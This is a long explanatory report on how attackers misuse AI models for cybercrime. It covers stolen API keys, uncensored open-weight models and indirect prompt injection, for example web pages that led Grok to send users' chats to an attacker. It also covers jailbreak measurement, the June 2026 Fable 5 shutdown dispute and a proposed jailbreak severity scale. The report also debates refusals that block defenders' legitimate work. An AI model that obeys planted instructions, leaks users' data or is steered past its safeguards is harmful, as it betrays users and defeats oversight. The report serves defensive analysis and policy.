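In January 2025 Google thought attackers were using its Gemini models mostly to save time. Later that year Sandra Joyce, who heads its threat intelligence group, wrote that attackers had begun to experiment with malware that uses AI while it runs. iTnews' *State-sponsored threat actors abuse Gemini AI, Google says* reported that hackers working for China, Iran, Russia and North Korea had all misused Gemini in 2025. Some posed as students in a hacking competition, the same sort of story Talos found in its logs.

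In February 2026, Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* still described gains in productivity. But the May edition reported that criminals had planned a mass attack using a zero-day, a flaw that the software's maker doesn't yet know about. For the first time, Google believed that AI had helped develop such an attack. It told the software's maker and may have stopped the attack in time. The evidence for AI's role was indirect. The code read like a textbook and included a made-up severity score, as a language model's code might. Google did not think the criminals had used Gemini.

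The same report describes North Korean hackers who sent thousands of repetitive prompts to analyse known flaws and test ways to exploit them. It also describes PROMPTSPY, a malicious Android program that sends Gemini a description of what is on the victim's screen and gets back instructions on where to tap. But Google found that attackers, like everyone else, most often used AI for research and fixing problems, and that propagandists had gained no breakthrough abilities from it.

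By September, Google was warning that criminals and states increasingly used AI to automate and expand their attacks, according to *AI Is Giving Lesser-Resourced Attackers Nation-State-Level Reach, Google Warns* (Townsend, 2026). Google Threat Intelligence Group titled its November edition *Agentic Threat Activity Crosses a Significant Threshold*.

Anthropic has published the most detailed cases. In August 2025 it said a criminal had used Claude Code to scan thousands of remote-access points for vulnerable systems. Engadget's *Anthropic admits its AI is being used to conduct cybercrime* reported at least 17 targets, including healthcare and emergency services, and some six-figure ransom demands. The next month Anthropic detected a spying campaign that it attributed with high confidence to a Chinese state-sponsored group. It said the group had used Claude Code to attack roughly 30 organizations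 and had broken into a small number of them.

Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) covers December 2025 to August 2026. Five of its cases show the range of people involved.

| Attacker | Aim | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Russian-speaking spies, linked by public reporting to the state-backed group Midnight Blizzard | Government email and drone technology, mainly from Ukraine and Europe | Targeted more than 20 organizations and copied email from at least eight |
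| Chinese-speaking group that included two university students | Unknown software flaws and intelligence on foreign governments | Targeted about 50 organizations and found more than a dozen possible flaws in one month |
| Suspected affiliates of the criminal group ShinyHunters | Data to sell or hold for ransom | Took more than a terabyte from one technology provider |
| One French-speaking political activist | Data on European parties, media and think tanks | Took about 140,000 records, including people's political opinions |
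| Russian-speaking criminal | Money, then access to an unreleased Claude model | Attacked about 30 AI companies in four days but never reached the model |

The Russian-speaking spies had AI agents check whether security products could detect their malicious software. If one did, the agents rewrote the software until the products no longer detected it. Defenders used to slow attackers down by learning to recognize their tools, and Anthropic fears that this advantage is disappearing.

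Governments also use Claude to watch their own citizens and opponents. Axios' *Governments are turning to Claude to automate spying* (2026) quotes Jacob Klein, Anthropic's head of threat intelligence, who said AI had made surveillance cheaper but had not fundamentally changed whom governments target. One employee or contractor can now automate work that used to need a team of analysts.

Anthropic's cyber cases only partly support its conclusion that sophisticated attacks no longer require sophisticated attackers. The activist worked alone, but built a custom scanner and exploited a previously undocumented flaw with Claude's help. One of the two students had interned at a security company and was applying for a job in offensive hacking. These people achieved far more than they could have without AI, but they don't seem to have been beginners. The amateur who broke into 14 companies is better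 evidence for Anthropic's conclusion than most of its own cases.

The company also says that these cases are not typical misuse. The law firm Mishcon de Reya summarized broader data from Anthropic on 832 accounts, of which 67.3% had used AI to write malicious software and 6.5% to move through a network after breaking in. The data covers only misuse that Anthropic caught, so the percentages don't measure how common AI use is among criminals. Sophos, a security company, studied criminal forums and found that only a limited number of attackers had added generative AI to their tools, but its article is undated and this may have changed.

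Only one of the cases in Anthropic's 2026 report involved its strongest models, Fable and Mythos. In that case, someone tried to copy a model's abilities by training another model on its answers. Stronger safeguards may be part of the reason there weren't more. But Fable 5 came out late in the period the report covers and was unavailable for part of it, and Anthropic can report only the misuse it notices.

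### Stolen accounts

Many attackers use somebody else's account. A company that builds software on Claude or Gemini identifies itself with an API key, a string of characters that works much like a password. Careless programmers leave these keys in public code and phone apps, where criminals search for them.

Anthropic says criminals want stolen keys because they can resell them, use them to run attacks at the owner's expense, and make the activity look like the owner's. The French-speaking activist ran a month-long campaign entirely on stolen keys. ShinyHunters affiliates took a key from one victim and used it for about three weeks to attack others. The amateur in the 14-company case had copied a software developer's installation of Claude Code and kept several more in his files.

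People buy and sell this access. Trim told forum members where to buy a Claude key for $4. Trend Micro's *One Man, One AI, One Fake Persona* describes a lone Russian-speaking fraudster who used a jailbroken Gemini to run a political Telegram channel with about 17,000 subscribers and to rotate his stolen keys. Sellers also cheat their customers. One group advertised cheap access to Claude, secretly supplied a different model, and stole the buyers' real Claude logins to sell to other resellers.

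Other attackers create accounts in bulk, so a ban on one account does little to disrupt them. Google Threat Intelligence Group found hackers linked to China using tools that automatically open and cancel paid accounts, or that combine many accounts into one service.

Treating a new account as a warning sign is one of the more promising ideas for catching people who split up a harmful task, but it works less well when an attacker uses a stolen key, because the key belongs to an established account. A monitor that groups requests by content, like the one Brown and colleagues built, should be less affected because it doesn't depend on who seems to be sending them.

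### Models without safeguards

Some attackers skip jailbreaks and download an open-weight model, often an "uncensored" version that rarely refuses, which they run on their own or rented computers. No company can then read their prompts, ban them or add a new classifier.

One Spanish-speaking hacker in the Cisco Talos study was looking for flaws in small apps that run inside the Telegram messaging service and handle cryptocurrency. The first model refused to help, and the hacker spent a long time trying to persuade it before switching to an uncensored model. That model did the work, and the hacker then let it search a list of apps automatically. The model copied a database with more than 1,300 users and several hundred cryptocurrency wallet records from at least one app.

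People still pay for stolen Claude keys, which suggests that uncensored models aren't always good enough. Trim recommended less restricted models for when Claude refused, but still chose Claude for the most demanding part of the product. Axios also noted that the hackers in Talos's study mostly used closed models, but this is weaker evidence than it seems because Talos found its logs on machines running coding agents that usually connect to closed models.

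Some sellers also use "uncensored" as a sales pitch. WormGPT was a criminal chatbot that reportedly shut down in 2023, and new versions later appeared on Telegram. Hackread's *WormGPT Makes a Comeback Using Jailbroken Grok and Mixtral Models* reported that these were well-known companies' models with jailbreaks applied, so customers were paying for a prompt someone else had written. The version built on Grok, which runs on the servers of Elon Musk's company xAI, would stop working if xAI fixed the weakness or closed the account. The other used Mixtral, an open-weight model that nobody can withdraw.

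The use of unrestricted models is the hardest part of the subject to measure. Mishcon de Reya points out that the most skilled attackers may choose open models to avoid Anthropic's monitoring. Such attackers would then not appear in the AI companies' reports or in a study of logs that careless people left behind. OALABS argues that broader refusals would hurt defenders more than attackers, who can switch to another model.

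### Turning an assistant against its user

An attacker can try to rob someone through their AI assistant without ever talking to it. With indirect prompt injection, the attacker plants an instruction in something the assistant will read, such as a web page or a shared document, and the assistant may follow it as if it came from the user.

If an assistant can read a user's messages and send information out, a planted instruction can make it leak those messages. Refusal training does little to prevent this, because people want assistants to look up old messages and open links. The attacker doesn't need an account with the AI company, so the company may have no account to ban.

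SC Media's *New attack bypasses AI guardrails by encrypting malicious prompts* (2026) reports that in August 2026 Rony Utevsky, a researcher at the security company Adversa, demonstrated an attack using a web page with a disguised instruction. When a user asked Grok to summarize the page, Grok sent the user's chats and other personal information to an address that an attacker could control. Filters that scanned the incoming text missed the instruction. In another demonstration earlier that week, a similar attack made Microsoft 365 Copilot, an assistant for office work, reveal a password.

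Grok's maker had known about the weakness since June, but the assistant was still leaking data when the news came out in August. Users could hardly have prevented the theft, since asking for a summary of a web page is ordinary.

These were demonstrations, and SC Media mentions no real victims of either. A researcher can choose the page, the assistant and a moment when everything works, but a criminal also has to avoid notice while getting people to open the page with the right assistant. The demonstrations show that the theft is possible, but not how often it would succeed against the public.

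Real attackers have also used prompt injection. In the clearest cases in Anthropic's 2026 report, they targeted companies' automated systems rather than people chatting with an assistant. The Russian-speaking criminal who wanted an unreleased Claude model planted instructions in an AI vendor's automated testing system. The system revealed its passwords and keys, including the vendor's keys for several companies' models. The attacker then tried similar methods on about 30 AI companies. Other attackers used prompt injection to steal keys from services built with LiteLLM, a program that connects software to many models.

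A stolen API key is easier to sell than a stranger's chat history, which may be why criminals began by stealing keys. An automated system also has no user to notice if it behaves strangely.

Attackers can often get the same keys without manipulating a model. In March 2026 a criminal group called TeamPCP said it had tampered with several widely used programs, including LiteLLM. Google Threat Intelligence Group found that TeamPCP had added ordinary password-stealing code to them, then made money from what it stole by working with extortion gangs. Other criminals published malicious add-ons for OpenClaw, an open-source agent, with hidden code that ran on the user's computer. Google concluded that attackers were mostly targeting the software around the leading models and had not found a breakthrough against the models themselves. Making models immune to prompt injection would not have stopped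 the tampering with LiteLLM or the hidden code in the OpenClaw add-ons.

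## How serious is a given jailbreak, and who decides?

People have bypassed AI models' safeguards both to break into companies and to get better jokes. Researchers most often report the attack success rate, which is the share of attempts, or of forbidden requests, for which a judge decides that a bypass worked. This rate can count both kinds of bypass as successes, and it depends heavily on how the researchers set up the test.

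### What the percentage depends on

Hong, Wu and colleagues (2026) measured this dependence in *SoK: Systematizing LLM Prompt Security*. They ran 20 published attacks on 11 models, with and without nine defences, using the same 100 harmful requests and three automatic judges. Every test was a single message and its reply.

Whether attacks raise or lower the share of harmful requests a model answers depends on the model. Ministral-8B, a small open-weight model, answered 55% of the harmful requests when researchers asked directly, but an average of 25% when they applied 16 attacks. Many attacks disguise a request as code, reversed text or a picture made of keyboard characters, and a small model may be unable to work out what the user wants. GPT-4.1 answered only 12% of the direct requests but 39% under attack. Someone who compared only the attack figures would conclude that Ministral was the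 safer model.

An average over many attacks can also hide a serious weakness, because an attacker needs only one method that works. GPT-5.2 gave harmful answers in about 5% of tests across the 16 attacks, but one method succeeded 42% of the time.

Many attacks use a second language model to write the prompts. Hong and colleagues ran one such attack on the same target, changing only this helper model, and the success rate went from 27% to 61%. With two other helpers, the rate was in the low forties, partly because they sometimes refused to help write an attack.

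The judge made the biggest difference. The researchers ran the saved answers from that experiment through one automatic judge twice. It rated 3–18% of the answers harmful, depending on the helper, when given the original harmful requests alongside them, and 83–94% when given the disguised prompts instead. A different judge, given only the answers, rated 27–61% harmful. The high figures may come from the judge counting the menacing prompt against the answer, and the low ones from it failing to recognize an answer to a reworded request. No humans checked the answers, so nobody knows which figure is closest to the truth.

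The choice of judge even determined whether one defence, an added safety instruction, seemed to work. The instruction raised the rate of harmful answers by about three percentage points according to the main judge, but lowered it by two points according to a cruder judge that only checked whether the reply began like a refusal.

The researchers deliberately chose 50 requests that models tended to answer and 50 that they tended to refuse, so the study's averages don't represent typical behavior. The comparisons are more useful because each one changes a single part of the test. They agree with Zhang and colleagues, who found that the choice of judge also made a very large difference in longer conversations.

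A success rate based only on whether a model was willing to answer counts a useless recipe for a nerve agent the same as a correct one, even if willingness is judged perfectly.

### A hundred tries

A jailbreak that works 1% of the time can still be useful to a prober, who can send it repeatedly. If every attempt has the same chance of success, *p*, and the attempts are independent, the chance of at least one success in *n* attempts is 1 − (1 − *p*)^*n*. When *p* is 1%, this chance passes 50% at the 69th attempt and reaches about 63% by the 100th.

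| Chance per attempt | 10 attempts | 100 attempts | 1,000 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 1% | 10% | 63% |
| 1% | 10% | 63% | Over 99.9% |
| 5% | 40% | 99% | Over 99.9% |

Real attempts are rarely independent. A 1% success rate might mean that the model always answers one particular request in 100 and always refuses the other 99, so repeating a refused request would achieve nothing. But a prober who learns from each refusal will do better than the figures in the table.

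Repeated attempts also give the service evidence it can act on. Suppose it bans an account after 20 blocked messages. A prober with a 1% chance of success per message then has an 18% chance of succeeding before losing the account. With five accounts, the prober gets 100 attempts and a 63% chance, so the limit helps only if accounts are hard to get or the service can link them.

Published jailbreak success rates often leave out chance variation in a model's answers. Hong and colleagues set the models to choose the most probable next word every time, which makes an experiment easier to repeat. Ordinary chat services usually vary their answers, so a user who sends the same message twice may get a refusal and then an answer.

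An attack success rate would be much easier to interpret if it were reported with the target, the number of tries and the judge, but it still wouldn't show how much harm the answers could do. In June 2026, one of the world's most capable models went offline because of a disagreement over how much harm a jailbreak's answers could do.

### Three days in June

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 on 9 June. It describes Mythos as better at finding and exploiting software flaws than any other model and all but the most skilled people. Anthropic gave Mythos to a few partners in Project Glasswing, its programme for defensive security work, and released Fable to the public with the extra classifiers. It had doubled its safeguards staff in the month before the launch.

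Pliny the Liberator soon claimed to have jailbroken Fable, but Anthropic disputed the claim. According to Resilient Cyber's *Do We Need a CVSS for AI Jailbreaks?*, the claimed methods included look-alike characters and fictional stories. Pliny's screenshots could show that the model had answered, but the dispute was about whether the answers would help someone do harm, which screenshots could not show.

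Katie Moussouris, a security expert to whom Anthropic showed a research paper from Amazon, described the work in Luta Security's *The Fable 5 Export Controls Harm US Cyber Defense*. The researchers took open-source code with publicly known flaws and added new code in which they had planted flaws. Fable refused to review the code for security problems but repaired it when asked to do that instead. The researchers then took several more steps, partly by hand, to turn the results into scripts that tested the repairs.

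After the government learned of the report, Anthropic received an export-control directive at 5:21 p.m. Eastern time on Friday, 12 June. The order barred all foreign nationals from using Fable 5 and Mythos 5, including those living in the United States and those working for Anthropic. The company had no reliable way to check its users' nationality, so it shut both models down for everyone. Its other models stayed online. Willison, whose script sent Fable a greeting every minute to detect when it went offline, lost access at 9:59 p.m. CNAS called the order the first use of export-control powers to restrict an AI model.

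### Why officials might have been right to worry

The government published little of its reasoning. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* says the letter gave no details of the security concern. CNAS reports that the administration described the finding as a jailbreak from a "highly credible trusted partner", and that the order followed when Anthropic did not immediately fix the problem and disable access. CNAS also mentions reports from several companies besides Amazon.

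The case for acting was stronger than this thin record suggests. Fable was safe to sell to the public only if its safeguards kept people from using Mythos's capabilities, and researchers had bypassed one of them within days using an easy technique. Kahn (2026) reported that Moussouris, who opposed the order, also considered the jailbreak easy.

Amazon tested the technique on known and planted flaws, so an official who read the paper could see that Fable had handled easy examples, but not whether it would stop at hard ones that nobody had discovered. British government testers had also made progress towards a universal jailbreak. The government could lift a suspension that proved unnecessary, but if a hostile state had found a way to use Mythos's full abilities, a later fix could not have taken back the flaws that state had already found.

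Several people familiar with Amazon's concerns said the main one was Fable's ability to write "proofs of concept", according to Axios' *Trump's Anthropic crackdown rattles cyber defenders* (2026). A proof of concept is code that shows a flaw is real by exploiting it. In its first statement, Anthropic mentioned only that the technique had identified a few minor, previously known flaws. On 30 June it confirmed that in one case the model had also produced code showing how to exploit a flaw. Anthropic's own rules for Fable list developing such code among the high-risk uses its classifiers should block.

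The order was poorly suited to these worries. It restricted access by nationality, so under its terms an American criminal could have kept using Fable while a Canadian hospital's security team could not. It also covered Mythos, which Anthropic had given only to selected partners.

Some people suspected other motives. Senator Mark Warner, quoted in CyberScoop, pointed to the administration's "hostility toward Anthropic" and its willingness to weaken other export controls. Willison highlighted a remark in Axios from an unnamed source familiar with the administration's thinking, who said the dispute might come down to a change of attitude by the company. One anonymous remark is weak evidence, but such motives are hard to rule out when the government has not explained its technical case.

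### Two different objections

Anthropic argued that the jailbreak was real but minor. In its tests, GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.8 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7 could all identify the flaws in Amazon's report, and Anthropic said they needed no bypass to do so. Every model it tried, including the much weaker Claude Haiku 4.5, could produce the same demonstration of the one exploit.

This is strong evidence that the answers Amazon obtained gave attackers almost nothing new, but weaker evidence about what the technique could do. Anthropic also says the technique exposed none of Mythos's unique abilities, but the comparisons it describes cover only the flaws in the report. To reassure a sceptical official, Anthropic would have needed to try the same technique on difficult, undiscovered flaws and show that Fable's other safeguards stopped it.

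The company also argued that every safeguard in the industry has some narrow weakness, so a government that recalled a model for each one would halt almost all new releases. The premise has mathematical support. Resilient Cyber describes a proof, published in June 2026 by Apostol Vassilev of the US standards agency NIST, that no finite set of guardrails can withstand every adversarial prompt. The proof doesn't measure how hard the remaining bypasses are to find or how much damage they can do, so it rules out perfection as a standard but doesn't establish a different one.

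Moussouris denied that there was a jailbreak. In her account for Luta Security, the company she runs, she said that defenders find flaws, fix them and test the fixes every day, and that Fable was right to help. She argued that removing this ability would make the model worse at repairing software.

Much of the disagreement is about what to call the scripts. A script that checks a fix often has to attempt the attack that the fix should prevent. If the attack succeeds on the old version of the program and fails on the new one, the fix works. A defender's test script can therefore also be a proof of concept that helps an attacker target anyone who hasn't installed the fix.

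Moussouris's argument is awkward for Anthropic. If asking for a repair was legitimate, Fable's refusal to review the same code was either a mistake or a precaution that protected nobody, because users could get much the same information by rewording the request. She would presumably remove the refusal. The government instead wanted to make repairs as hard to get as reviews.

Anthropic had chosen to show her the paper, so she was not a neutral bystander, but she told The Atlantic that the company was not paying her. She also sits on a technical advisory committee of the Commerce Department, which issued the order. She had seen a similar mistake in 2013, when the Wassenaar Arrangement, an international agreement on export controls, added "intrusion software" in language so broad that it covered reporting flaws and responding to attacks. Moussouris was part of the American group that spent years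 negotiating exemptions.

Dozens of other security experts signed an open letter on 15 June asking the government to lift the controls. Moussouris acknowledged that most of them had not read Amazon's paper. Their signatures show how much defenders valued the model, but add little evidence about how dangerous the bypass was.

### The price of going back online

On 26 June the government let some American organizations use Mythos again. It lifted the controls on 30 June, and Fable returned the next day, nearly three weeks after the shutdown. Bove (2026), in *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*, described the result as a fragile truce.

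Fable came back with the new classifier, which blocks Amazon's technique more than 99% of the time but flags more harmless programming requests. Resilient Cyber states that CAISI, the US government's testing centre, verified the 99% figure, but Anthropic credits CAISI only with a general judgement that the safeguards were strong.

Moussouris had predicted that any attempt to fix the behaviour would only weaken the model for defenders. In Luta Security's *Fable 5 Is Back, But We're Still Slowing Down Defenders*, she wrote that this had happened, because defenders spend their days on routine coding and debugging. She added that most organizations will never qualify for Mythos, so those that most need help will often get the weaker fallback model. Anthropic did not publish how many more harmless requests the classifier flags, so it is hard to tell how seriously this affects defenders.

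The new classifier is also hard to reconcile with Anthropic's own defence. If many other models could do what Amazon made Fable do, blocking it in Fable did little to protect the public. An attacker could use GPT-5.5, or Opus 4.8, which now receives the requests that Fable blocks. The change made more sense as a way to satisfy the government than as a way to stop attacks, and programmers had requests refused as a result.

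### Five levels, four measures

The two sides had no common way to rate how serious the bypass was. In early July Anthropic published a draft of a shared scale, called Cyber Jailbreak Severity, which it is developing with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other Glasswing partners. The scale covers only cybersecurity and runs from CJS-0 (none, or "informational") through low, medium and high to CJS-4 (critical). Each level is meant to be several times more serious than the one below.

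An assessor gives the jailbreak points on four measures.

| Measure | What it covers | Low score | High score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capability gain | How far the jailbreak takes attackers beyond their existing tools | Other tools or weaker models can do the same | Matches experts' work, or speeds experts up significantly |
| Breadth | How many targets and kinds of attack it works on | Works on one flaw only | Works on many |
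| Ease of weaponization | How much effort it takes to turn the jailbreak into an attack | Needs skilled prompting and many retries | Works on the first or second try |
| Discoverability | How easily an attacker could get hold of the technique | Takes months of specialist work, or a trusted reporter keeps it secret | Already public |

Capability gain concerns skill at hacking, while ease of weaponization concerns skill at using a language model. A jailbreak could therefore be very hard to operate and still give an expert hacker something valuable. Unreliable answers reduce the capability gain, because an attacker who has to pick the one good answer out of ten is still supplying the expertise.

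The assessor adds up the points to get a level, which they can then raise but not lower. They might raise it if the jailbreak produced a single devastating result, if no fix is likely soon, or if the jailbreak becomes much worse when combined with another known weakness.

If a jailbreak's capability gain is zero, the scoring stops and it is rated CJS-0, however easy or well known it is. *Anthropic widens Fable 5 safeguards & rates jailbreaks* (Mitchell, 2026) gives two of Anthropic's examples from opposite ends of the scale. A publicly shared prompt that switches off a model's safety behaviour for many kinds of attack is CJS-4, while getting a model to produce a harmless SQL injection example found in common tutorials is CJS-0.

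The rule makes sense as a way to ignore trivial findings, but it makes the rating depend heavily on the judgement of capability gain. If Anthropic is right that other models could do everything Fable did, Amazon's bypass has a capability gain of zero and is rated CJS-0. If an assessor thought the technique might reach slightly beyond other models and gave it one point, the other three measures would count. Discoverability would score high because anyone could read about the technique in the news by then, and using it took no great skill with language models. Two assessors could therefore agree on every other fact and still give the bypass very different ratings.

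### Log4Shell, then and now

Anthropic illustrates the rule with Log4Shell, a flaw made public in December 2021 that let attackers run their own code on servers that ran a very widely used logging component.

If someone had jailbroken a model just before then and got it to find the flaw, when no other tool could, the capability gain would have been large, because the attacker would have had a secret way into much of the internet. A jailbreak that gets a model to find the same flaw today provides no gain and is rated CJS-0, because every scanner already detects Log4Shell.

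The 2021 case also shows why assessors need the power to raise a level. If the technique had worked only on Log4Shell, it would have scored zero for breadth, lowering the total for one of the worst flaws in years. The draft lists a new, hard-to-find critical flaw in widely used software as one reason to override the sum.

In the week after Log4Shell became public, attackers were exploiting it all over the world and many servers were still unprotected. A jailbreak that only found the flaw would have scored little or nothing, because the flaw was already widely known. A jailbreak that wrote a reliable attack for novices might have scored more. The scale measures how much a jailbreak adds to the danger, which is the right measure for deciding whether to withdraw a model but a very poor one for deciding which servers to repair first.

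### When rivals move the baseline

Because the baseline moves, a company's jailbreaks get lower severity ratings whenever its competitors release stronger models. Suppose a jailbreak lets Fable find a class of flaws that no other public model can find, and assessors rate its severity high. Six months later, a rival releases a model that finds those flaws without a jailbreak. The Fable jailbreak drops to CJS-0 although Anthropic has fixed nothing, and attackers now have two ways to get the same help.

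In the extreme case, every company could use the argument to excuse itself. If three companies' models have similar weaknesses, each company can truthfully say that a bypass of its model adds nothing to what people can already get from the other two. None of them then has an urgent reason to act, even though the public would be safer if all three did.

Anthropic would reply that a safeguard is justified only if it makes an attack harder, and that blocking a task anyone can do elsewhere inconveniences defenders without slowing attackers. This is persuasive when the alternative is an open-weight model, which nobody can recall, but less so when it is another company's hosted model, which that company could soon restrict. The draft counts both as existing tools. Listing them separately would be more informative, as would dating each rating and naming the models that the assessors used for comparison.

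Comparing models on one task may also miss why an attacker prefers a particular model, as the trade in stolen Claude keys suggests. Amazon's examples showed that weaker models could find the same flaws in the same code, but not whether those models could work through a large, unfamiliar system for hours and produce something useful.

CNAS proposes four measures that would capture more of this. Three resemble Anthropic's: how many kinds of request a jailbreak works on, how dangerous the resulting help is, and how widely the technique could spread. The fourth, depth, is whether the jailbreak works for one message, a whole conversation or an agent's long task. The Anthropic draft has no separate measure of depth, though a bypass that lasts through hours of an agent's work seems plainly worse than one that yields a single answer. CNAS also treats help that is already available elsewhere as less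 serious, but availability alone doesn't settle its assessment.

### Who should keep the score

Whoever judges the capability gain to be zero determines the result, and Anthropic's proposal doesn't specify who would make that judgment. Resilient Cyber, a newsletter for security professionals, warns that a scale owned by the companies it rates will have the same credibility problem as software makers that score their own flaws. The rule against lowering a calculated level gives some protection against a company playing down bad news, but not if the company itself awards the points. Anthropic has already used the scale's terms in its own favour when describing Fable 5.1.

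Amazon's part in the drafting helps a little, because Amazon reported the bypass that Anthropic considers minor. A scale that both companies accept would at least have been tested against one real disagreement. But Amazon, Microsoft and Google also develop or sell AI models, and all of them would benefit from a standard under which few jailbreaks justify a recall.

CNAS would give the job to CAISI and the National Security Agency. The two agencies would reproduce each reported jailbreak, test it on other companies' models, rate it and recommend a response, from a simple fix to checking users' identities or closing public access. This would have answered the most important factual question about Fable before the shutdown rather than after it. But the agencies belong to the same government that issued the order, so people who share Warner's suspicions would want them to publish their reasoning.

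Resilient Cyber prefers an industry body such as OWASP, a non-profit that publishes widely used lists of software risks and is developing a broader AI Vulnerability Scoring System. The newsletter discloses that its writer is a founding member of that project. Representatives of Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, NIST and the National Security Agency are also founding members, so the companies have some influence over the project, but no single company controls it.

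The history of ordinary software flaws suggests that people will misuse a jailbreak severity score, whoever assigns it. For nearly two decades the industry has rated flaws from 0 to 10 on the Common Vulnerability Scoring System, which inspired Anthropic's draft. Organizations came to use the score to decide what to fix first, although the basic score ignores whether anyone is exploiting a flaw and whether the affected machine is connected to anything important. Resilient Cyber cites research that found choosing repairs by this score alone was no better than choosing at random. CISA, the US cybersecurity agency, has since stopped basing federal repair deadlines on it.

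A jailbreak rating could go wrong in the same way, because it describes the technique and not where someone uses it. The same bypass is a minor embarrassment in a shop's chatbot but an emergency in an agent that can change a company's live systems. Each organization would have to adjust the rating for its own systems, and Resilient Cyber expects that most won't, since most never did for ordinary flaws.

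Anthropic accepts that the government should have the final word in some cases. In a statement on 12 June, Anthropic supported giving the government power to block unsafe releases, provided the law sets out a transparent and fair process based on technical facts. At the end of June, it promised to give government testers earlier access to its models and their safeguards, report significant jailbreaks quickly, and staff its channels for jailbreak reports around the clock. It also promised to begin deploying temporary protections against the most severe class of jailbreaks as soon as it had confirmed their severity. These promises are voluntary, and the last takes effect only after Anthropic itself has assessed the jailbreak.

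## Can a developer tell a researcher from an attacker?

A severity scale rates a technique, but a safeguard has to handle a single request, usually without knowing who sent it. A hobbyist, a professional tester and a thief may all ask a model to find the flaw in the same piece of code. Asking them why helps little, because anyone can invent a purpose. Criminals' logs contain many false claims of permission, and the ordinary users in Grosse and Ebert's survey often gave no better reason than entertainment.

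In biology, honest work can look alarming, and someone with a weapons project can describe it in much the same terms as a legitimate researcher would. Anthropic notes that making a live vaccine means growing the pathogen it protects against. Scientists developed captopril, a drug for high blood pressure, by isolating the parts of a snake's venom that make blood pressure crash.

### Why most alarms are false

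Suppose a service receives 1,000,000 requests, of which 1,000 are malicious. Its filter catches 95% of the malicious requests and wrongly flags 1% of the legitimate ones. It therefore flags 950 malicious requests and 9,990 legitimate ones, so only about 9% of its flags are correct. The share is this low because legitimate requests are so much more common than malicious ones.

| Filter | Malicious requests flagged | Legitimate requests flagged | Flags that are right |
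|---|---|---|---|
| Catches 95%, wrongly flags 1% | 950 | 9,990 | 9% |
| Catches 100%, wrongly flags 1% | 1,000 | 9,990 | 9% |
| Catches 95%, wrongly flags 0.1% | 950 | 999 | 49% |
| Catches 99%, wrongly flags 10% | 990 | 99,900 | 1% |

Cutting the false positive rate to a tenth of its current level raises the share of flags that are correct to about half. Catching the last 50 malicious requests hardly changes that share.

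Whether 9% is good enough depends on how much harm the malicious requests could do. The original filter wrongly flags about 10.5 requests for every one it flags correctly. So blocking everything it flags is worthwhile if a malicious request that gets through does, on average, more than 10.5 times as much damage as a wrongful refusal. A request for a slightly more polished scam email might not meet that threshold, but a request for help with a step towards a biological weapon easily would.

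Severe enough harm could justify even the filter in the last row. Compared with the original, it stops 40 more malicious requests and refuses 89,910 more legitimate ones, or about 2,250 for each extra malicious request stopped. Anthropic made a similar choice when it launched Fable 5 with a safety margin that covered almost all of biology. Its tests suggested that the model could give a weapon maker abilities unavailable elsewhere. Anthropic said the alternative was to hold back the whole model for weeks or months.

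The response to a flag matters too. When nine flags in ten are wrong, banning every flagged account would be indefensible, but sending a biology student to a weaker model is only an annoyance. Blocking an attacker also does less good if they can get the same help elsewhere. If half of the blocked attackers do, an attack has to do 21 times as much harm as a refusal for the original filter to prevent as much harm as it causes.

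### Signals beyond the text

A developer can improve these odds with information that isn't in the request.

| Signal | What it can show | What it can't show | Cost in privacy and access |
|---|---|---|---|
| Account history | Whether a request fits the user's usual work | Who is using the account today | The company keeps records, and newcomers look suspicious |
| Linked sessions | Whether separate requests add up to something harmful | Work done on other companies' models, or whether strangers are sharing answers | The company compares conversations that users thought were separate |
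| Payment and identity checks | Who is responsible, and often where they are | What they intend | Users hand over documents, and anonymous researchers lose access |
| Proof of authorization | That a system's owner agreed to a test | Whether the tester stays within the agreement | Clients' confidential details reach the AI company, and people without clients lose out |
| What happens after the answer | How someone used the help | Anything, if the user doesn't come back | Monitoring continues after the conversation, and the evidence may arrive too late |

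Suppose 60% of the malicious requests in the example come from accounts less than a week old, compared with 5% of the legitimate ones, and the filter works equally well on old and new accounts. If the service blocks flagged requests only when they come from new accounts, it stops 570 malicious requests and about 500 legitimate ones, so slightly more than half of the requests it blocks are malicious. It also lets through 380 malicious requests that the filter flagged, and attackers who learn about the rule can get around it by waiting until their accounts are a week old.

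Some accounts have an innocent history because the user really does innocent work. In its September 2026 report on misuse, Anthropic describes a group in Russia that used Claude to build software for a swarm of explosive drones. The group opened its accounts between late 2025 and early 2026 and started on the drones in mid-May. Anthropic linked nine accounts to the group, eight of which had been used only for ordinary freelance jobs.

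Another user in the same report claimed to make equipment for the American defence industry, but Anthropic believes this person was connected to a Chinese manufacturer. An identity check might have exposed this user. But real credentials don't guarantee good intentions. One suspected ShinyHunters affiliate claimed to have collected bug bounties of $2,000 and $5,000 from two companies that the affiliate had also broken into and extorted. If the claim is true, a criminal could have shown a developer real evidence of legitimate security work.

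Proof of authorization would be better than taking the user's word, but a model can't easily tell whether the signature on an agreement is real or whether the signer owns the system.

The clearest evidence of intent tends to come last. For example, a group in northern Yemen hid what its software was for and split the work over many sessions. Claude's safeguards blocked many, but not all, of its requests. The group then test-fired a guided rocket, apparently without success, and within hours asked Claude what had gone wrong, which few students of control engineering would have reason to ask. By the time Anthropic banned the accounts, the group had built a simulation toolkit that worked without Claude.

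### Verified access

Because a stranger's intent is hard to judge, developers have started to check some users in advance and relax the safeguards for them. This can work because of the base rate. If only one request in 100,000 from verified users is malicious, the original filter would flag more than 1,000 harmless requests for every malicious one. A looser filter makes sense for that group even if a few attackers get verified.

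Anthropic's main scheme for security professionals had one level until October 2026 and now has three. Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* (2026) gives the terms.

| Level | Who can apply | What it unlocks | Maximum users | Target for a decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Defense Access | Organizations and individuals | Incident response, malware analysis, confirming that a flaw is real | No default limit | Two days |
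| Red Team Access | Organizations | Authorized penetration testing, writing exploits and attack tools | 75 | Two weeks, though demand has caused delays |
| Specialized Access | Organizations | Authorized attacks on critical systems such as power grids, research into the most severe techniques | 25 | None |

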